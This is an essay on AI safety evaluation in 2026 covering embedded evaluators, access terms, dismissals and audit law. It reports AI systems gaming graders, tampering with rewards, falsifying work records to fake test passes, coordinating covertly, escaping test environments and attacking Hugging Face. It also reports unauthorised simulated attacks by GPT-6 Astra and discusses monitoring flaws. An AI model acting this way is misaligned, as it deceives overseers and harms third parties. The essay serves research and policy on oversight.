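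Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's prospectus in October that the company would not slow down on its own. It has now slowed down for at least six weeks, though no incident forced it to. It may still have been responding to outside pressure, since the summer's incidents had led to critical letters from Congress. Amodei had also called on the whole industry to slow down, and a delay at his own company made that call easier to defend.

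Six weeks is much less than the year or two he had hoped to gain for alignment research. Amodei still opposed a complete stop, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. That leaves the judgement to the company, as the new version of its scaling policy does.

### What insiders found and what they missed

Some of the most useful safety research of 2026 would have been very hard to do outside a developer. To find out whether faulty training tasks could cause the kind of behaviour seen in the summer's incidents, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It would also interfere with its own reward and give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader.

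Anthropic also ran the cyber simulations on the same model before this training and on several of its public models. None misbehaved as much as the model did after the training. An outside group could have designed the experiment, but it would have needed Anthropic's environments and a frontier model to train. The result supports Anthropic's case for doing safety research inside a developer. It also suggests that the developer's own training created some of the danger, though Anthropic does not claim that cheating is the only cause of misalignment.

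Safety work inside a developer can miss faults. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack nearby security systems instead of solving a difficult cyber task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, but Astra never did, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far. But the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, Mint reports. The tests were different, so both results may be right, but relying only on its own testing would have given OpenAI a more favourable picture of Astra.

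### How to count RLHF

People disagree about how much safety research speeds up capability work, even in the case of RLHF, the usual example.

In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write as a formula. They showed a person pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which came closer to a backflip. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour.

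OpenAI applied the method to language models and reported the results in 2022. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning stage took less than 2 per cent of the computation OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. ChatGPT, which also used RLHF, appeared later that year and set off a race to sell similar products.

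People can reach opposite conclusions about whether RLHF made models much more capable, depending on which measure they cite. RLHF greatly increased what customers can get a model to do, but it seems to have had a much smaller effect on the knowledge and reasoning already in the network. When OpenAI gave GPT-4 a set of exams before and after RLHF, its average score went from 73.7 to 74.0 per cent.

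They also disagree about what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano argued in 2023 that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT nearly as good by training it to imitate well-written answers. He also thought that holding back an easy improvement would only have led to a larger jump later. On this view, RLHF sped up little that mattered and gave safety researchers a basis for better methods. Ellen's objection to safety work at developers suggests the opposite, because a model that sells brings in money for the next one. Investment did follow ChatGPT, but nobody can test how much of it would have come without RLHF.

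The safety work of 2026 had similarly mixed effects on speed. Monitoring takes computing power that OpenAI could otherwise use for research or customers. Repairing a training task that rewards cheating probably makes a model both safer and more useful, because the model must then learn to do the task. Safeguards can delay a release and later make it possible. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its protections, then judged them good enough to release a model with Critical cyber capabilities.

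Safety researchers do not avoid this problem by working elsewhere, since DPO came from a university and helped companies that sell frontier models.

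## Whether evaluators can have inside access and stay independent

Safety researchers who work for a developer can see how it trains its models, but the developer's managers control their jobs. Outside evaluators work for someone else, but they usually see only what the developer shows them. In 2026 several organisations tried using embedded evaluators, who have an outside employer but work inside a developer with some of the access its employees have.

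### The Hugging Face investigation

In early July 2026 OpenAI ran a cyber test on tens of thousands of AI agents that were each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and by 11 July about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. At the end of the month OpenAI invited three outsiders to study what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR.

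Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that a fault in the test had made impossible, and they were looking for a way to fake a pass. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would read the records of their work, so they put a lot of effort into falsifying them. OpenAI's own staff might have discovered all this, but the public would then have had to rely on OpenAI's account.

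The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which had planned a single two-day visit. The company invited them back in early August, when they asked how it had put the data together and ran more experiments, and again in mid-August, when it gave them fuller records because they had pointed out gaps. The extra time improved the report. They learned only on the last visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, was an agent's name.

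OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training, a break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems, or the company's response to the attack. They could therefore tell the public what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI had investigated properly or whether its planned remedies were any good.

The three evaluators had more than 70,000 messages and files to read, along with about 1,300 long transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They could not read it all in the time available, so they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the work of these other agents was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

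METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models. The investigators had the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report. OpenAI allowed them to print only thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than 100. They paraphrased some of the others. They stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

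METR still needed developers' goodwill. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators after the next serious incident. This concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions. Few auditors are so open about this kind of pressure, but readers cannot tell which sentences it softened.

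A commenter on the online version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that anyone doing a fuller investigation should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce its behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, somebody would also retrain the model without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Only the developer, or someone with a great deal of its computing power, could retrain a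 frontier model this way.

### What Amodei and Altman promised

Amodei proposed a more lasting arrangement in September, when he promised independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the evaluators would be able to observe training, speak to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Altman made a matching promise of "employee-like access" on 12 September, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

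Evaluators had usually worked under much narrower terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to the company's claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* explains that developers used to call in outsiders only after post-training, shortly before a release. Evaluators who arrive that late cannot observe bad behaviour as it develops during training, or what the model does while only the company's staff are using it. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test, so even a careful review just before a release would have come too late to prevent it.

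According to Mother Jones, METR wrote in October that outsiders who run experiments on unreleased models should ideally be able to use the same code and computer systems as an employee studying similar questions. Apollo Research wants access to all relevant data, logs and documents, so that its evaluation would work even if a developer tried to hide something unfavourable.

TecnoAndroid reports an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research. Researchers sometimes test whether a model will resist being switched off. A model might do well because it accepts human control, or because its developer trained it for that particular test. Its answers look the same in both cases, but someone who can read the training data may be able to tell the difference.

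AI companies also have reason to be careful, as they worry about evaluators taking secrets to their rivals, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. An evaluator that works for several developers could easily do this without meaning to. OpenAI's rules for evaluators, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which presumably address this concern.

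### A three-week trial at OpenAI

METR and Redwood tested such an arrangement before Amodei and Altman made their promises. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in its system for monitoring its own agents. The visits partly overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation. According to CNA, the researchers could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and talk to some of its technical staff. Someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found flaws, and OpenAI says it has fixed at least those that affected its production safeguards.

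The evaluators had weaker rights to publish than the Hugging Face investigators. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, about ten weeks after the trial ended. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

Some of this is kept secret for good reason, since a detailed account of unfixed flaws could help an attacker, or even one of the agents under observation. But that does not explain why evaluators should be barred from saying that a redaction exists. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

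Inside access helped here, because an outsider who could only send questions to a model could not have read the code that monitors it. The trial also benefited OpenAI, which learned about weaknesses before somebody exploited them. The trial did much less for the public, who still had to trust OpenAI about the repairs.

### OpenAI's agreements with four organisations

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of models saved during training. The four organisations have quite different jobs, and the access each gets depends on its job.

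METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including behaviour that the company's own tests missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz points out that, according to an OpenAI footnote, this covers less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. METR and OpenAI had not yet agreed on the scope of a further review of OpenAI's monitoring.

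Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will use its own software to monitor training and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, and he has a point. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but anyone who wants an independent verdict on the company will learn less from an engineer helping it than from an auditor. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

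Transluce, a non-profit, will examine how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Its staff will see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can also use a handful of models, including at least one that is for internal use only, and read those models' raw reasoning.

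Transluce and its staff take no payment. OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and desks, and must approve each member of the team. Transluce can ask to see more, and will publish a list of which requests OpenAI allowed and refused. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors of the foundation that oversees the company.

OpenAI can remove confidential information from the public report, but Transluce can say whether the removals seriously affected its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that only OpenAI's employees use, and only the committee will receive the full findings. If Transluce found that such a model was deceiving the staff who tested it, the committee could act on the finding, but the public would not learn of it and outsiders could not check whether the committee had acted. OpenAI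 and Transluce hope to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz says it would also cover how OpenAI uses test results when it decides whether to release a model.

### Apollo's terms

Apollo's assessment is the largest of those with a published size. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, that is 24 months of labour, compared with about six weeks in the summer trial and 18 days in the Hugging Face investigation.

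Apollo wants to find out whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the methods that people use to align or control them, or to control the models that come after them. It has divided the problem into four questions:

- Does training reward subversion?
- Do models attempt it in tests designed to bring it out?
- Do they attempt it while OpenAI's employees use them?
- Would a model's written reasoning reveal it?

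These questions cover much more than a test of a finished model would. To answer the first, for instance, Apollo has to know which actions earned rewards. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI will supply the relevant code, datasets and training results, including the rewards and any available reasoning, and let Apollo question copies of models saved at different stages.

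OpenAI can withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it makes the company look bad. That promise is useful, but an evaluator may find it hard to enforce. Training data can be both commercially valuable and embarrassing, and the evaluator cannot judge the company's reason for withholding a file without seeing the file.

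OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that person, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewards and the other on the remaining questions. It cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that OpenAI switched off a monitoring tool for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs, if it has them, or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but could not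 repeat the story.

This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes. It also makes a worried employee less useful to an evaluator, since that employee may know about something that was never logged. Apollo has at least secured the right to explain publicly how its access was limited, which it considers essential. METR and Redwood did not have this protection for redactions in the summer.

Apollo already knows some of the work it will assess, because it had tested OpenAI's training against deception. This experience should help its staff know where to look. It may also make them slower to criticise methods they have studied with OpenAI, although Apollo's public complaints since the agreement suggest it is willing to disagree.

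### Accenture at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic named a much larger firm, the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. The evaluators will test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values, according to CNBC (2026). Anthropic promised them access like an employee's, which is broader than the access OpenAI has given to Transluce or Apollo.

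Anthropic also pays Accenture directly. It said it did so because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term governments or a pooled fund should pay. It acknowledged that nobody had yet settled what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Neither company has shown how Accenture would publish a verdict that Anthropic disliked, so it's hard to compare Accenture's freedom with Apollo's.

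The payment is only part of Accenture's interest in Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership, including a joint business group that encourages other firms to adopt Anthropic's AI. A harsh report on the safety of the Claude models could hurt Accenture's own sales. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should serve as an embedded evaluator while doing other significant business with the same developer.

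Anthropic and Accenture have not answered this objection in public. NPR found that their press releases did not mention the possible conflict. Anthropic did not reply to NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases. The best case for the arrangement is that Anthropic wanted to begin quickly and a large firm can supply far more people than a small charity. Accenture could also keep the evaluators separate from its sales staff, though they would still share an employer.

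Anthropic was also discussing trials with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own money. METR had already carried out an unpaid review of whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, and was investigating Anthropic's security incidents. METR stated that its summary of the review did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

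### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

Most of the critics think the agreements are useful but fall well short of the access Altman promised. Transluce agrees, describing its own terms as not comparable to employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews valuable because employees can point out what researchers have overlooked.

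Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible evaluators without being forced to. He objected that the projects were short and that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That check matters because a company can have excellent rules and still ignore them under pressure. Mother Jones made similar criticisms, though its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

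Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the evaluators would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for judging its safety claims. A spokeswoman, Gaby Raila, said there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that OpenAI expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. The company added that evaluators could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance.

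The November agreements do not provide employee-like access in the usual sense, though OpenAI could later extend them until they do. Ordinary employees can talk to their colleagues without first asking permission, and most keep their access for longer than six weeks. OpenAI still has a fair argument for starting small, because few employees can read every file at a large company, and an outsider who could would be a serious security risk.

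In December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". According to EconoTimes, researchers at Nightingale warned that such limited access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result.

OpenAI called Meinke's claim a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026) reports an OpenAI employee's reply that the "part" was the complete training run of a frontier model.

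The two accounts may describe the same offer. A complete training run would give Apollo a lot of evidence about what that model learned to do for rewards, but much less about how models behave when employees use them, which Apollo had also planned to study. OpenAI might open more of its records later, since it had described the access it announced in November as being for the first stage of Apollo's work. Outsiders know about the disagreement only because Apollo kept the right to discuss its limits in public.

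### Three dismissals

Embedded evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had broken company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information.

Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI might search their personal phones for messages. He feared this would make it easier for the company to neglect safety in private.

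OpenAI disputed their account. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was completing contracts with them, and it announced those contracts the following month. Both sides could be sincere, since a company has to stop employees from passing on secrets, and an employee helping an investigation may honestly believe the investigators need a particular document. Without seeing the messages and the policies, outsiders can't tell whether the three broke the rules or whether OpenAI would have dismissed them for the same conduct in another setting.

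The dismissals could discourage employees from helping evaluators even if they were entirely justified. An engineer who is unsure what the rules allow has a good reason to say nothing. Mowshowitz raised this concern about the November agreements, under which the company decides who may talk. It might help if OpenAI gave employees written permission to answer an evaluator's questions on a defined subject, and promised not to punish them for answers given in good faith.

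Balesni also complained about seeing evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised access like an employee's, and by his account, nobody had a good answer.

### Money and bargaining power

METR takes no money from OpenAI or Anthropic, so neither can threaten to stop paying it. Its $71 million in new commitments is more than five times what the charity received in contributions in 2024, $13.6 million. But it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, while Glass.ai counted more than 11,000 people at four frontier developers. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $500 billion, about 7,000 times METR's new funding, though over a longer period.

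METR also depends on developers for things that donors cannot easily supply. The free use of OpenAI's models during the six-day Hugging Face investigation was worth about 3 per cent of METR's 2024 contributions. METR could perhaps pay for such use now, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model that the developer did not want to share.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. But evaluators do have one source of leverage, their reputation. OpenAI gains credibility when METR agrees to examine it, and would lose some if METR publicly walked away. This is probably why Transluce and Apollo could insist on telling readers about their limits. The threat of walking away is weak, however, if another evaluator would accept the terms the first one refused.

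A commercial evaluator has to worry about its next contract too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's report whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report. With a common fund, as Anthropic suggested, developers would no longer pay evaluators directly. But if developers still chose their own evaluators, a firm known for harsh reports might get few invitations even if it was well funded.

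### What the law adds

NPR reports that, in the White House accord of 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Nvidia pledged to monitor their systems and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It gives evaluators no right to enter a company, and each company can choose its evaluator and decide what that evaluator sees.

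OpenAI said its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that they satisfy those commitments. If he is right, a developer can honour the accord with a six-week review of selected tests, which is much less than Altman promised.

California has gone further by legislating on outside auditors. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that test whether AI companies meet safety standards. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills.

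Fathom, a policy non-profit, proposed in 2025 that governments license such organisations. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large AI companies for their income and start approving whatever they were shown. A licence or a register can keep out auditors who are incompetent or too close to the companies. But neither on its own obliges a developer to open its code and training records, so an auditor with only official recognition would still need the developer's consent.

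The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, could change that. Independent verification organisations are one of its main provisions, and their earlier draft would have required frontier developers to hire licensed auditors. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told one of the sponsors that the company supported the provision. He has also written that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for technical assessments, but that California could help set the rules in the meantime.

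Even if developers had to hire an auditor, they could still dispute what the auditor may see. NPR reported soon after the accord that no law yet both required outside evaluations and specified how extensive they must be. The European Union's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers use outside evaluators.

Governments can already get information without a developer's consent after something has gone wrong. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI developers in 2026. In November California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. A court can order a company to hand over records in a case like this. But those records go to the parties and their experts for the lawsuit, and METR would still need OpenAI's permission to watch the next model in training.
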